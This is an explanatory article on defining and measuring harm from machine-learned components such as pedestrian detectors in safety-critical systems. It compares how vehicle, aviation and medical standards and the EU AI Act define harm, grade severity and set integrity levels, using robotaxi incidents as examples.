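# Defining and measuring harm from machine-learned components in safety-critical systems

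## Background: learned components and the language of safety analysis

Safety analysis determines what harm a machine could do, how severe it would be and how often it would occur, ideally before any harm happens. Engineers developed its methods for valves, relays and hand-written software. Cars, aircraft and medical devices now also contain learned components, whose input-output behaviour engineers fit to data instead of writing by hand. The older methods suit these components poorly, but regulators still expect the analysis. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, and according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk.

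### Where a learned component sits

One example of a safety-critical system is a small driverless vehicle that carries passengers through a city. A camera photographs the street many times a second. An object detector, a neural network, draws a labelled box around each pedestrian, cyclist and car in each picture. A tracker links the boxes from one picture to the next and estimates where each object is heading. A planner then chooses a path and a speed, and the brakes carry out its commands. The detector is the only learned component in this example. Programmers wrote the tracker and planner, although in many vehicles these are learned too.

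Engineers train the detector on pictures in which people have marked the objects. A training algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the boxes the network draws resemble the human marks. Nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), a study of the main safety standard for car electronics, argues that a category such as "pedestrian" may have no complete specification. Partial rules are still possible. The paper's example is that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, which a programmer could use to discard some false detections.

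The vehicle's detector will make some errors, however well it is trained. Its training pictures cover only part of what it could encounter on the street, and dangerous scenes are often rarer in them than ordinary ones. An assessor cannot read the network's weights the way they would read a program. If engineers retrain the network on slightly different data, its internal structure can change a great deal even where its behaviour hardly does, so an earlier assessment may not hold for the new version.

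The city vehicle is a convenient example because its parts are separate. Some developers have instead trained a single network to turn camera images directly into steering commands. A vehicle built this way has no detector whose boxes an assessor could compare with the street. Salay and colleagues advised against this design under ISO 26262 because the standard assumes a stable hierarchy of distinct parts.

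### From an error to a harm

Safety engineers use separate words for the stages between a wrong output and an injured person.

| Link | Meaning | Example in the city vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Component error | A wrong output for some input | The detector draws no box around a woman at the kerb |
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The vehicle fails to brake for a person in its path |
| Hazardous event | The hazard in a situation where it can hurt someone | The woman steps out 15 metres ahead of the vehicle, which keeps going at 40 km/h |
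| Harm | An unwanted outcome that the analysis counts as a safety matter | The vehicle hits her and breaks her leg |
| Risk | The probability of harm combined with its severity | One broken leg per five million kilometres |

In its simplest form, risk is expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm's probability multiplied by its severity. Suppose the vehicle breaks someone's leg once every five million kilometres and bruises someone once every million, and an analyst scores a broken leg at 10 and a bruise at 1. The expected harm is then 10/5 + 1 = 3 points per million kilometres. These figures are invented. The result depends as much on the analyst's severity scores as on how often each injury occurs.

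Most component errors do not lead to harm. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one frame and finds her in the next, a twentieth of a second later, the tracker has probably kept her position and the planner brakes as it should. Harm can also occur without any malfunction. ISO 26262 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health (other standards count more outcomes) and recognises only hazards caused by malfunctions. Salay and colleagues object that a driver may stop watching the road because an assistance system usually steers well, which is dangerous even though the system has not malfunctioned.

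The sources define "error", "fault" and "failure" differently. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aircraft, rail and car industries, uses a convention in which a fault causes an error and the error may cause a failure. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) follows a software standard in which a fault is the manifestation of an error. In machine learning, an error is a mismatch between prediction and truth, and "component error" in the table has this meaning.

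### Why a loss is not a harm

Training needs a number to reduce, and that number is the loss. Write x for an input, here a picture, y for the true answer, and h(x) for the detector's prediction. The loss L(h(x), y) scores the distance between prediction and truth. A very simple loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Over m examples the average loss is

average loss = (1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + L(h(x₂), y₂) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)].

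Training looks for weights that make this average small, but engineers want a small expected loss, E[L(h(X), Y)], taken over all the pictures the detector will process in use. Statisticians also call the expected loss "risk", a word that has a different meaning in safety engineering.

Two pedestrian detectors can have the same average loss but differ greatly on the road. On 10,000 test pictures, one might miss ten pedestrians, while the other finds every pedestrian but reports ten who are not there. Both have an average loss of 10/10,000 = 0.001. Delseny and colleagues rate a missed pedestrian as catastrophic but a false detection as only major, since it may cause needless hard braking.

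Engineers can respond by penalizing a miss more heavily than a phantom in the loss, and Delseny and colleagues suggest something similar. This helps, but a weighted loss still treats all misses alike. Missing a pedestrian behind a fence produces the same score as missing one in front of the bumper, because L contains only the prediction and the truth. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, note that harm to people may also depend on the input, which would give a function of the form L(x, h(x), y). Even that is not enough for the city vehicle, because whether the miss injures anyone depends on the vehicle's speed, what the tracker has stored and what the planner does next, which may not be visible in the image.

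Another weakness of the average is that engineers compute it on the pictures they have. Statistical theory bounds the gap between that average and the expected loss in use, provided the pictures in both cases come from the same distribution, but the bounds are loose for large networks. In one calculation, Delseny and colleagues found that holding the gap to about 1 in 100,000 takes around 10¹⁵ training examples, and they call the approach practically intractable.

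### Risk and epistemic uncertainty

Suppose engineers have tested the detector on 50,000 encounters with pedestrians in rain at dusk, and it missed 50. They can't predict which pedestrian it will miss next, but they have a usable estimate of the miss rate, one in a thousand. Now suppose the detector encounters street performers on stilts, who appeared in none of its training or test pictures. It may find all of them or none, and the engineers have no usable estimate of how often it will miss one.

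In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) distinguishes risk from epistemic uncertainty. Under risk, the outcome is unknown but its probability distribution is known, so an analyst can calculate an expected loss. Under epistemic uncertainty, the distribution is also partly or wholly unknown because the analyst lacks knowledge that they could in principle obtain. Varshney defines safety as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty for outcomes severe enough to count as harmful. The definition includes epistemic uncertainty because harm often occurs in conditions that are rare or unexpected.

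Training addresses only the first half, by lowering average loss where there are data. Where there are none, the detector's output depends on assumptions built into the type of network and the training method, and the data can't correct a bad assumption. Even when a diagnostic model's average performance is excellent, it may be used on only a handful of patients in one clinic, and the average guarantees little about the result for any of them.

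Some decision theorists criticize the distinction because they hold that probability can express every kind of uncertainty. On their view, an engineer who has never seen the detector meet a stilt-walker should state a degree of belief, say a 30% chance of a miss. Delseny and colleagues have some sympathy with this view, and think a subjective reading of probability suits safety analysis best under uncertainty, as long as the analyst declares it. But the 30% is a guess, while the one-in-a-thousand estimate rests on 50,000 encounters. An analyst who multiplies them without marking the difference will produce a figure that looks better founded than it is. The remedies also differ. Better brakes reduce the harm from a known miss rate, whereas engineers can address ignorance about stilt-walkers by collecting new pictures or keeping the vehicle away from festivals.

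### The operational design domain

Keeping the vehicle away from festivals means restricting its operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, uses the definition in SAE J3016, the usual vocabulary for driving automation. The domain is the set of operating conditions for which engineers have specifically designed a driving system or one of its features. These can include weather, geography, time of day, traffic and the road itself. One example in Standardland's *ODD* would suit the city vehicle well. It limits driving to a defined area, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h). Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft UN rules, also lists other road users among the things a manufacturer must describe.

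A domain limits the scope of the safety analysis. The developer has to show that the vehicle is safe enough inside the domain, and may have to narrow the domain if they cannot. Guidance from the University of York also requires the vehicle to detect when the domain's conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by a manoeuvre that leaves little risk, such as stopping at the roadside.

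A domain's limits are only as reliable as the means of detecting them, which may itself be a learned component. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a motorway feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel when perception software judges the lane markings and road shape to be suitable. If the software wrongly judges them suitable, drivers may let go where they still need to steer. Uncertainty also remains within the domain. A vehicle travelling at 20 mph, in daylight and in a permitted district, can still encounter a stilt-walker.

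### Why the older methods do not carry over

*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) traces industrial safety practice to two principles in IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 derives. These are probabilistic analysis of failures and a disciplined life cycle for finding and removing design errors. Broadly, both principles are applied to hardware, but only the life cycle is applied to software.

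Hardware parts fail at random, for instance through wear or radiation, and manufacturers can test large numbers of them to measure their failure rates, which analysts then combine. If two independent brake circuits each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 100 million. Aviation relies heavily on such calculations. For a large airliner, the rate of losing a function as critical as flight control must not exceed 10⁻⁹ per hour.

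Software does not wear out. A bug produces the same failure whenever the same circumstances recur, until somebody changes the design. Standards therefore require rigorous development, with more rigour where a failure could do more harm.

Researchers disagree about whether to treat a learned component's failures as random or systematic. Delseny and colleagues regard machine-learned models as subject to random errors, and propose writing an acceptable error rate into the specification, as engineers do for hardware. Khlaaf considers hardware techniques inapplicable because they assume random failures and do little to expose the design problems behind systematic ones. Both positions have merit. A trained detector with fixed weights gives essentially the same output for the same picture, so its mistakes are systematic, but the pictures it receives vary unpredictably. The detector therefore has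 an error rate, which depends on both the detector and the street where it is used.

How often a detector fails per hour depends on where it is used. Delseny and colleagues give the example of a detector that misses one obstacle in a thousand. In a city, where it has an obstacle to recognise every minute, it fails 60 × 0.001 = 0.06 times an hour on average. In the countryside, with one obstacle an hour, the same detector fails 0.001 times an hour, a sixtyfold difference. This comparison assumes that rural and urban obstacles are equally hard to see.

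Multiplying failure rates is equally unreliable. If a detector misses one pedestrian in a thousand, adding a second copy on the same camera feed leaves the chance that both miss at one in a thousand, not one in a million, because both copies fail on the same pictures. Salay and colleagues recommend redundant detectors with different models and different training sets. That should help, but a pedestrian in dark clothes at night is hard for most detectors, so how often two of them fail together has to be measured.

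Careful coding does not prevent errors that lie in a network's learned weights, so a vehicle will still miss pedestrians even if the software running the network is flawless. Salay and colleagues reviewed the 34 techniques that the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 lists for individual software units and found that about 40% did not apply to learned components. For example, a rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no counterpart in a neural network. More fundamentally, the standard assumes that developers can verify each part against a full specification, which a training set does not provide. Delseny and colleagues conclude that when a model's error rate is far above the acceptable risk, more careful coding will not solve the problem, and the system needs an independent safeguard around the model.

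ISO 26262 still covers hazards caused by malfunctions, while the newer ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as when a camera cannot make out an obstacle in certain light. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components and is meant for use alongside the other two, as *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains. An analysis under one standard can miss a risk that an analysis under another finds. Abbaspour and colleagues analysed unintended activation of a hands-off driving feature under ISO 26262 and assigned it to the class that requires no special safety measures, because the driver remains responsible. Their analysis under ISO 21448 found that the same event could cause severe injury and called for further work. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) rates ISO/PAS 8800 as the most comprehensive guidance on machine learning,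 but concludes that the standards together still do not cover all the limitations of deep neural networks.

### The questions in order

With no ready-made failure rate to look up, an analyst of the city vehicle has to work through these questions:

1. Which outcomes count as harm? A broken leg does. A scraped bumper or a blocked ambulance may or may not.
2. How severe is each harm, and above what level does it call for action?
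3. What is the comparison: a human driver, an older vehicle, or no journey at all?
4. By what path does a detector's error reach a person, and what can stop it on the way?
5. How often does that happen, per hour or per kilometre?
6. How much should the estimate allow for conditions that nobody tested?
7. How does an injury today weigh against harm that appears years later or builds up over many journeys?
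8. Is the harm that remains acceptable, and by whose rule?

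## Deciding which outcomes count as harm

Suppose the city vehicle stops behind a double-parked van in a narrow street because it finds no path that it rates as safe. An ambulance behind it waits four minutes until a remote operator moves the vehicle. Nobody in or near the vehicle is injured, and the vehicle is undamaged. Whether this counts as harm depends on the analyst's definition. The definition matters because any outcome it excludes gets no severity score or frequency in later steps and plays no part in the final judgement.

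### Definitions in standards and law

ISO 26262, the car-electronics standard, counts the fewest outcomes as harm. It defines harm as "physical injury or damage to the health of persons", a definition reproduced in the glossary *ISO 26262 용어*. This excludes property damage, a polluted stream, the death of an animal and a delayed ambulance. The standard also considers only harm caused by malfunctions. ISO 21448 does not have this restriction, but it counts the same outcomes as harm.

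ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises committees on how to cover safety in their standards, counts damage to property and to the environment as harm, along with injuries and damage to people's health. This is the 2014 definition, as quoted in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025). The 1999 definition, which Electropedia's *harm* (2013) reproduces, had "physical injury" where the newer one has only "injury". ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, dropped "physical" in 2019 and has the same definition as the newer Guide 51. According to Matrix Requirements' *What are the 3 main changes in the new ISO 14971 version?*, an annex to the standard now explains that data breaches and security failures can also harm people. Neither definition mentions obstruction or rights, and animals count only if the analyst treats them as property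 or as part of the environment.

A medical analyst also has to choose which harms in a chain to count. The Johner Institute, which advises device makers, notes that one event can set off a series of harms, each of which fits the ISO 14971 definition. If software misses a bleed on a brain scan, the patient may lose brain tissue, then speech, then the ability to live alone. Recording all three losses counts one missed bleed as three harms, but recording only the first may understate what happened. Counts are comparable only if the analyst applies the same choice to every patient.

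UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, uses the word "loss" instead of "harm". *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives the standard's definition of loss as "a substantive adverse outcome", ranging from damage to property or the environment, through injury to animals, to human death. This range again leaves out obstruction and rights. The definition also doesn't specify what counts as "substantive", and developers have some latitude because they define "safe" themselves in the safety case, the structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe.

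The EU AI Act covers the most kinds of outcome. As the European Commission's *Article 3* sets out, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of four results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

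The thresholds are high, so the definition leaves out minor injuries and temporary disruption. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), a broken leg would probably qualify as serious and a bruise would not. Property damage is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and the damage should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined.

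An analyst may borrow this definition for cars, but the Act does not require their makers to report serious incidents. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, only a few of the Act's articles apply to the group of products that includes cars, and the reporting duty is not among them. Makers of medical devices must report breaches of fundamental rights under the Act, but they report injuries under the separate rules for medical devices.

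### The case for a wider definition

Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a legal scholar, argue that the vehicle standards define safety too narrowly for a vehicle with no driver. Human drivers deal with situations that no specification covers, stay off roads the car cannot handle, make room for other people and obey the law. The standards could leave these tasks out of the definition of safety because the driver performed them. A driverless vehicle has to perform them itself, and when it fails, the result is often something other than an injury.

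Koopman and Widen support the argument with incidents from public roads. In the most serious one, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but also hit the pedestrian. After stopping, the robotaxi lost track of the pedestrian and started pulling over, dragging the person underneath it. The company portrayed this as a freak event that nobody could have foreseen. Koopman and Widen respond that a vehicle should not move again until it has located anyone it has just hit.

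All the definitions cover the pedestrian's injuries, but an assessor could argue that there was no hazard under ISO 26262 because the vehicle did not malfunction. Pulling over after a crash is normally a precaution, and the vehicle may have done what its designers intended. The company could also blame the driver who hit the pedestrian first. Under a note in Koopman and Widen's definition of loss, however, whether a loss occurred does not depend on who is to blame.

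Some robotaxi incidents are hard to fit into the existing definitions of harm. San Francisco's emergency responders reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department's count later reached 74. Often the vehicle had stopped because it could not handle a situation safely. Stopping lowers the risk of a crash but raises the risk for anyone waiting for emergency responders. When Koopman and Widen wrote about these cases, nobody had definitively shown that any of them harmed a person.

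Groups of robotaxis also got stranded. In one case, a line of them stopped after a nearby concert overloaded the mobile phone network. Koopman and Widen ask what would happen if an earthquake cut communications. Other robotaxis drove onto closed roads and into emergency scenes. Vehicles dragged downed power lines and barrier tape along a street, and one drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete.

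Koopman and Widen propose defining loss as any adverse outcome. They add two items to the list in UL 4600: damage to the system itself and "negative societal externalities", which are adverse effects on people outside the vehicle. Risk then combines the probability of a loss, or of a "pattern of losses", with its importance to the people affected. Eleven of the fire department's 74 reports, or 15%, may form one such pattern, because they came from in and around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. An analyst who read the reports one at a time would miss this cluster. However, the district is also one of the busiest in the country for emergency crews, so some clustering would occur even if robotaxis behaved identically everywhere.

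They also redefine acceptable safety as meeting a set of "safety constraints", which are limits that stakeholders place on risk or on other aspects of the system. They do this because designers cannot analyse every way a stopped vehicle might affect a city, but can follow a rule. One such rule would require the vehicle to leave the travel lane whenever a fire engine with its siren on is near, however low the software's estimate of the chance of a collision. Another would keep the vehicle out of a street where a robotaxi is already stuck.

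Nolte and colleagues agree that physical harm is too narrow a basis but think the new term "loss" mostly moves the complexity elsewhere. They see harm as the violation of something people value, such as physical wellbeing, mobility or legality, and an externality as an effect of that harm. Once "harm" includes such violations, the ordinary definition of risk as probability combined with severity needs no change.

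An analyst could also keep a narrow definition and trace consequences further. The blocked ambulance would then be a hazard, and the harm would be whatever the delay did to the patient. The AI Act's phrase "directly or indirectly" allows this. The European Commission treats an incident as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. One of its examples is a faulty analysis of a medical image that leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment.

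Tracing works reasonably well for a scan, because the hospital can follow the patient and re-examine the image, but it works badly for the San Francisco cases. Counting one of them would require showing that a particular person would have fared better if the crew had arrived a few minutes sooner, which is rarely possible. All 74 obstructions would then count as zero harms. Koopman and Widen's definition avoids the problem by counting the obstruction itself. They also doubt that a generous reading of the older definitions would last in practice, since a company that wants to spend little on compliance has a strong incentive to choose the cheapest reading.

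### Four incidents under five definitions

The table applies each list of outcomes to four of the incidents, whether or not the standard or law covers robotaxis. The results depend on two assumptions, that only the dragging caused an injury and that the wet concrete needed repair.

| Incident | ISO 26262 | Guide 51 and ISO 14971 | UL 4600 | AI Act "serious incident" | Proposed definition of loss |
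|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robotaxi drags a pedestrian | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robotaxi delays a fire crew | No | No | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Stranded robotaxis block a street | No | No | Probably not | No, the disruption is reversible | Yes |
| A robotaxi drives through a closed site into wet concrete | No | Yes, property damage | Yes, if the damage is substantive | Only if the damage is serious | Yes |

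The answer for UL 4600 is "probably not" in two rows because the range of harms in its definition starts at damaged property, but a long delay could still count as a substantive adverse outcome. The answers in the last row depend on luck. If the robotaxi had made the same error at the same site a day before the workers poured the concrete, there would have been no harm under either Guide 51 or UL 4600.

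The choice of definition can also determine whether a design change counts as an improvement. Suppose engineers update a fleet so that its vehicles stop more readily when their software's confidence is low. In this invented example, the fleet injured four people and blocked ten emergency vehicles in the year before the update, then injured two people and blocked forty emergency vehicles in the year after. The number of harms has halved under ISO 26262, but the number of losses has tripled under Koopman and Widen's definition, from 14 to 42.

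The update prevented two injuries and added thirty obstructions. These counts don't establish whether the city is better off, because a broken leg and a short delay are not equally bad. But an analyst who has both counts can work out what else they need to know, while one who recorded only injuries would have no reason to investigate the obstructions. If one in fifteen obstructions leads to an equally severe injury for someone waiting for help, that adds two injuries and cancels the benefit. The analyst can look for evidence about that proportion, for example in studies of ambulance delays.

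### Psychological harm, obstruction and rights

Dropping "physical" from the definition of harm in Guide 51 and ISO 14971 allowed psychological harm to count, provided it amounts to an injury or damage to health. The European Commission's threshold is a psychological disease that keeps someone from significant life activities, including day-to-day functioning. ISO 26262 is ambiguous about psychological harm. A depressive illness could count as damage to health if "physical" describes only the injury, but not if it also describes the damage. Practice seems to be moving towards including psychological harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety assurance as dealing with physical harm, environmental harm and "increasingly some psychological harm".

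Medicine has clearer examples of psychological harm than driving. Software that wrongly reports a tumour can cause months of severe anxiety without any physical injury. On the road, psychological harm usually accompanies a crash that is already in the log, but the log may omit some of the people affected, such as a passenger who sat in the robotaxi while it dragged the pedestrian. Psychological harm is hard to measure because symptoms may appear weeks later and may have other causes, so a developer who includes it also needs a way to follow people up.

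Some approval rules for automated vehicles already cover obstruction. Nolte and colleagues reviewed UN, EU, German and British rules and found that none of them explicitly defines safety or risk, so readers have to infer which harms count. The UN and EU rules deal mostly with death and injury. The German rules add traffic flow and compliance with traffic law, and the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 mentions traffic offences and inconvenience to the public.

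The German regulation also shows a problem with longer lists of harms. It requires that vehicles neither impair traffic flow nor endanger anyone. A vehicle that does not slow for every doubtful shape at the kerb will eventually endanger someone, but slowing that often impairs traffic flow. Nolte and colleagues point out that, taken literally, the wording prohibits automated vehicles altogether. They recommend wording that lets developers balance such aims and encourages them to document their reasons. A list of harms can therefore sensibly include obstructing traffic, but requiring that vehicles never do it is unworkable.

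Breaches of rights are the kind of harm furthest from traditional safety engineering. The examples in the European Commission's draft are recruitment software that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, credit scoring that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods, and biometric identification that is often wrong about people of particular backgrounds. A learned component in a vehicle or medical device could also work worse for some groups than for others. If a detector misses wheelchair users more often than other pedestrians, every definition already counts the resulting injuries. A definition that includes rights also counts the inequality itself, which the total number of injuries hides, and cases without any injury, such as a robotaxi service that does not pick up wheelchair users.

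The AI Act leaves rights out of its test for a "safety component". The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* explains that a part qualifies if it has a safety function or if its failure endangers "the health and safety of persons or property". Lane assistance qualifies because a sudden turn of the wheel could cause a collision. An analyst could reasonably separate rights from safety too, reporting injury rates by group in the safety analysis and leaving refusals of service to a legal review, provided that somebody carries out the review.

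### Whether a longer list dilutes attention

People who prefer a short list worry that a long one draws attention away from deaths and injuries. A team with a thousand reports of blocked lanes may take longer to reach the one report of a child whom the detector missed. The European Commission similarly describes limiting reports to serious incidents as a filter, without which authorities could receive a stream of reports that require no action from them. Feakins and colleagues find the same motive in work on the most capable general-purpose AI models, where some researchers try to keep the analysis on specific hazards by counting only catastrophes with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a flaw in such a model becomes hazardous only once the damage reaches that level, and who decides.

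Koopman and Widen partly answer this objection in their definitions. They expect some types of loss to be given a very low severity in some fields, so a blocked lane need not count as much as a death. Safety constraints also help, because a developer can set separate limits for injuries and obstructions so that a good result on one cannot hide a bad result on the other. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definitions the Commission's draft quotes, uses two levels. An "AI incident" includes any injury and any disruption of critical infrastructure, while a "serious AI incident" requires death, serious harm or irreversible disruption. A delayed fire crew might count as an "AI incident".

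This reply is convincing for a developer's own records, where an engineer can find every injury with one search. It is weaker for reports that officials have to read individually, and there the Commission's filter makes sense. The two lists can differ, but the developer should record events before filtering them, because nobody can find a pattern in 74 small events that were never recorded.

### Signs of a wrong choice

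A list of harms that is too short usually comes to light when people outside the company complain about something missing from its records. The San Francisco counts of 55 and 74 came from the emergency services, and an accident log could easily have missed those cases. ISO's vocabulary for accident analysis (2020) defines a road vehicle accident as an unintended event that involves at least one vehicle in motion and leads to injury or property damage. A robotaxi standing still in front of a fire engine meets neither condition, so a company could log every accident correctly and have no entry for it.

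An analyst can look for safety failures missing from the log before they cause a scandal by comparing it with fire-service records, complaints and local news for the same streets and months. If outsiders describe an event as a safety failure and the log does not contain it, either somebody failed to record it or the definition of harm excludes it. The analyst needs to find out which, because better record-keeping will help only in the first case.

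Recalls provide another check. Koopman and Widen describe a US recall of a driving system whose developers had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). The system was working as designed, so this behaviour would not have appeared in a log of malfunctions. Another US recall followed an investigation into collisions with emergency vehicles, which covered at least 14 crashes, 15 injuries and one death. That recall was based on the pattern of losses rather than a defect that engineers could reproduce, so a company that had examined each crash separately for a fault might have found nothing to fix.

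When a list of harms is too long, entries pile up and nobody acts on them. Suppose a fleet logs every stop of more than ten seconds in a traffic lane, and in a year no engineer changes anything as a result. Deleting the category would reopen the gap that the fire crews exposed. It would be better to raise the severity threshold, for instance by logging only stops that last longer than two minutes or delay an emergency vehicle.

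## Grading severity and setting thresholds

A fleet operator that logs a stop only when it lasts longer than two minutes has set a severity threshold. Shorter stops don't enter the safety record. Most schemes for grading harm have a threshold like this and divide the harms above it into classes. To compare two systems, an analyst also needs a way to weigh a few harms of one class against many of another.

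### A threshold on cost

The formal version of the threshold comes from the philosophy of engineering. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, sorted 24 principles of safety engineering into four categories and used the distinction between risk and uncertainty to explain them. Varshney drew on their work for the definition of safety given earlier. It starts from the cost of an outcome, which could be a numeric level of illness or injury. An unwanted outcome is a harm only if its cost exceeds some threshold. If c is the cost and τ the threshold, the condition is

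c(x, h(x), y) > τ.

The cost can depend on the input x, the prediction h(x) and the truth y. Suppose a model reads brain scans together with patient records and misses a small bleed in each of two patients. The prediction and the truth are the same for both, but one patient's record lists a blood-thinning drug, which makes that bleed more likely to grow. The cost of missing that bleed may exceed the threshold even if the cost of missing the other does not.

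According to Varshney and Alemzadeh, developers should reduce both expected cost and epistemic uncertainty for outcomes above the severity threshold, but need only reduce expected cost for those below it. Ordinary training roughly reduces expected cost if the loss reflects that cost. Varshney sorts whole applications by the same distinction. Medical diagnosis and prison sentencing are consequential, and their training samples may not represent the people concerned. A web portal choosing its top news story has billions of examples to learn from, and its errors have minor consequences.

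A city vehicle's pedestrian detector can make errors on either side of the severity threshold. If it detects a pedestrian who isn't there and the vehicle only slows gently, the error is below the threshold, and more training on similar streets is enough. If it misses a pedestrian in front of the bumper, the error is above the threshold, so engineers also have to look for conditions that their data do not cover.

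It can be hard to say what an outcome costs. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that a surgical robot has far too many possible outcomes for anyone to list them and ask surgeons to price each one. Their alternative is to learn from past events. Alemzadeh and others searched 14 years of reports to the US Food and Drug Administration for the causes and severity of incidents in robotic surgery, and for what the surgical team did next. (The definition also requires costs to be immediate, which excludes slow harms.)

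One objection is that a threshold can hide a lot of harm when it consists of many minor injuries. With the earlier scores of 1 for a bruise and 10 for a broken leg, and a threshold of 5, a fleet that bruises 500 people has caused no harms, while a fleet that breaks one leg has caused one. The bruises still add to expected cost, so a developer who follows the definition would try to reduce them, but a safety report that lists only harms would omit them.

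Varshney assigns costs to sets of events as well as to single events, so the 500 bruises, taken as a set, total 500 points and exceed the threshold. But almost any nuisance will exceed a fixed threshold if the analyst counts enough instances of it. A threshold for a set therefore has to specify the number of vehicles and the period, as in "more than 50 points per thousand vehicles per year". It seems best to use a single-event threshold only to decide which events engineers investigate individually, and to include every event, even a bruise, in the total cost.

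### Severity scales in use

Car safety engineers usually grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which runs from 1 for a minor injury to 6 for a virtually unsurvivable one. A person with several injuries gets the grade of the worst one, called the maximum AIS or MAIS.

ISO 26262 has four severity classes. S0 means no injuries, S1 light or moderate injuries, S2 severe injuries that the victim will probably survive, and S3 fatal injuries or ones the victim may well not survive. An annex to the standard links the classes to the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS) through a 10% rule. An event is S3 if it has more than a 10% chance of causing an injury of AIS 5 or 6. If not, it is S2 if the chance of AIS 3 or worse exceeds 10%, and otherwise S1 if the chance of any injury exceeds 10%. The severity class therefore already depends on a probability, so a collision with a 9% chance of killing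 someone can be S2.

Aviation authorities classify failures of a large aircraft as having no safety effect or as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The class depends on injuries and on how much the failure reduces safety margins and adds to the crew's workload, so a failure that hurts nobody can still be major. The maximum probability per flight hour is 10⁻⁵ for major failures, 10⁻⁷ for hazardous ones and 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic ones. ISO 14971 lets makers of medical devices define their own severity levels, and its companion guidance gives an example with five, from negligible to catastrophic.

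The scales disagree about the same injury, as the table shows for some typical outcomes.

| Outcome | ISO 26262 | Large aircraft | Medical device, example scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief discomfort | S0 | Minor | Negligible |
| A bruise | S1 | Major | Minor |
| A broken leg that needs surgery | S1 or S2 | Hazardous | Serious |
| Paralysis from a severed spinal cord | S3 | Hazardous | Critical |
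| One passenger or patient dies | S3 | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Fifty people die | S3 | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |

Only the aviation scale distinguishes one death from fifty. The ISO 26262 scale puts both in S3, which matters little for a small car but could matter for a driverless bus. A word such as "minor" or "serious" also means little until the analyst names the scale.

### Rating an integrity level

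In ISO 26262, the severity class is one of three inputs to the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which determines how rigorous development must be. The other two are exposure, from E1 to E4, and controllability, from C1 to C3. E4 means the vehicle spends more than about 10% of its operating time in the situation. C1 means at least 99% of drivers or other people involved could avoid the harm. The threshold for C2 is 90%, and C3 applies when fewer than 90% could avoid it.

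The standard uses a lookup table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A sum of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, the most demanding level. Anything lower is "QM", for quality management, and needs no special safety measures. An event rated S0 gets no ASIL, so the line between S0 and S1 is a severity threshold.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, include a case that shows the steps. A car is slowing down at 40 km/h towards an urban junction when its powertrain produces drive force that nobody asked for. A pedestrian or cyclist is crossing the lane 33 metres ahead. Engineers rated the case as follows:

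- Severity is S3, because a car at this speed can kill a person on foot or on a bicycle.
- Exposure is E4, because cars approach urban junctions all the time.
- Controllability is C1, because the driver is already slowing and has room to stop.

The sum is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, which gives ASIL B. The C1 rating looks reasonable. At 40 km/h a car covers 11 metres in the second that a driver may need to react, and hard braking at 7 m/s² then stops it in another 9 metres, provided that the brakes overpower the unwanted drive force. The total of 20 metres is well within the 33 metres available. If the person had stepped out 15 metres ahead, the driver could not have stopped in time and C1 would be wrong.

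If the city vehicle has no driver, nobody can press a brake pedal, and the person crossing may not notice the danger soon enough to jump clear. An analyst who therefore chooses C3 gets 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, or ASIL D, two levels higher than with a driver. It is safer to rate the hazard at C3 and give automatic emergency braking credit later, as a safeguard whose failures engineers have measured. Choosing C1 because the emergency brake replaces the driver would assume that the brake works when the rest of the system has failed, but it may depend on the same camera.

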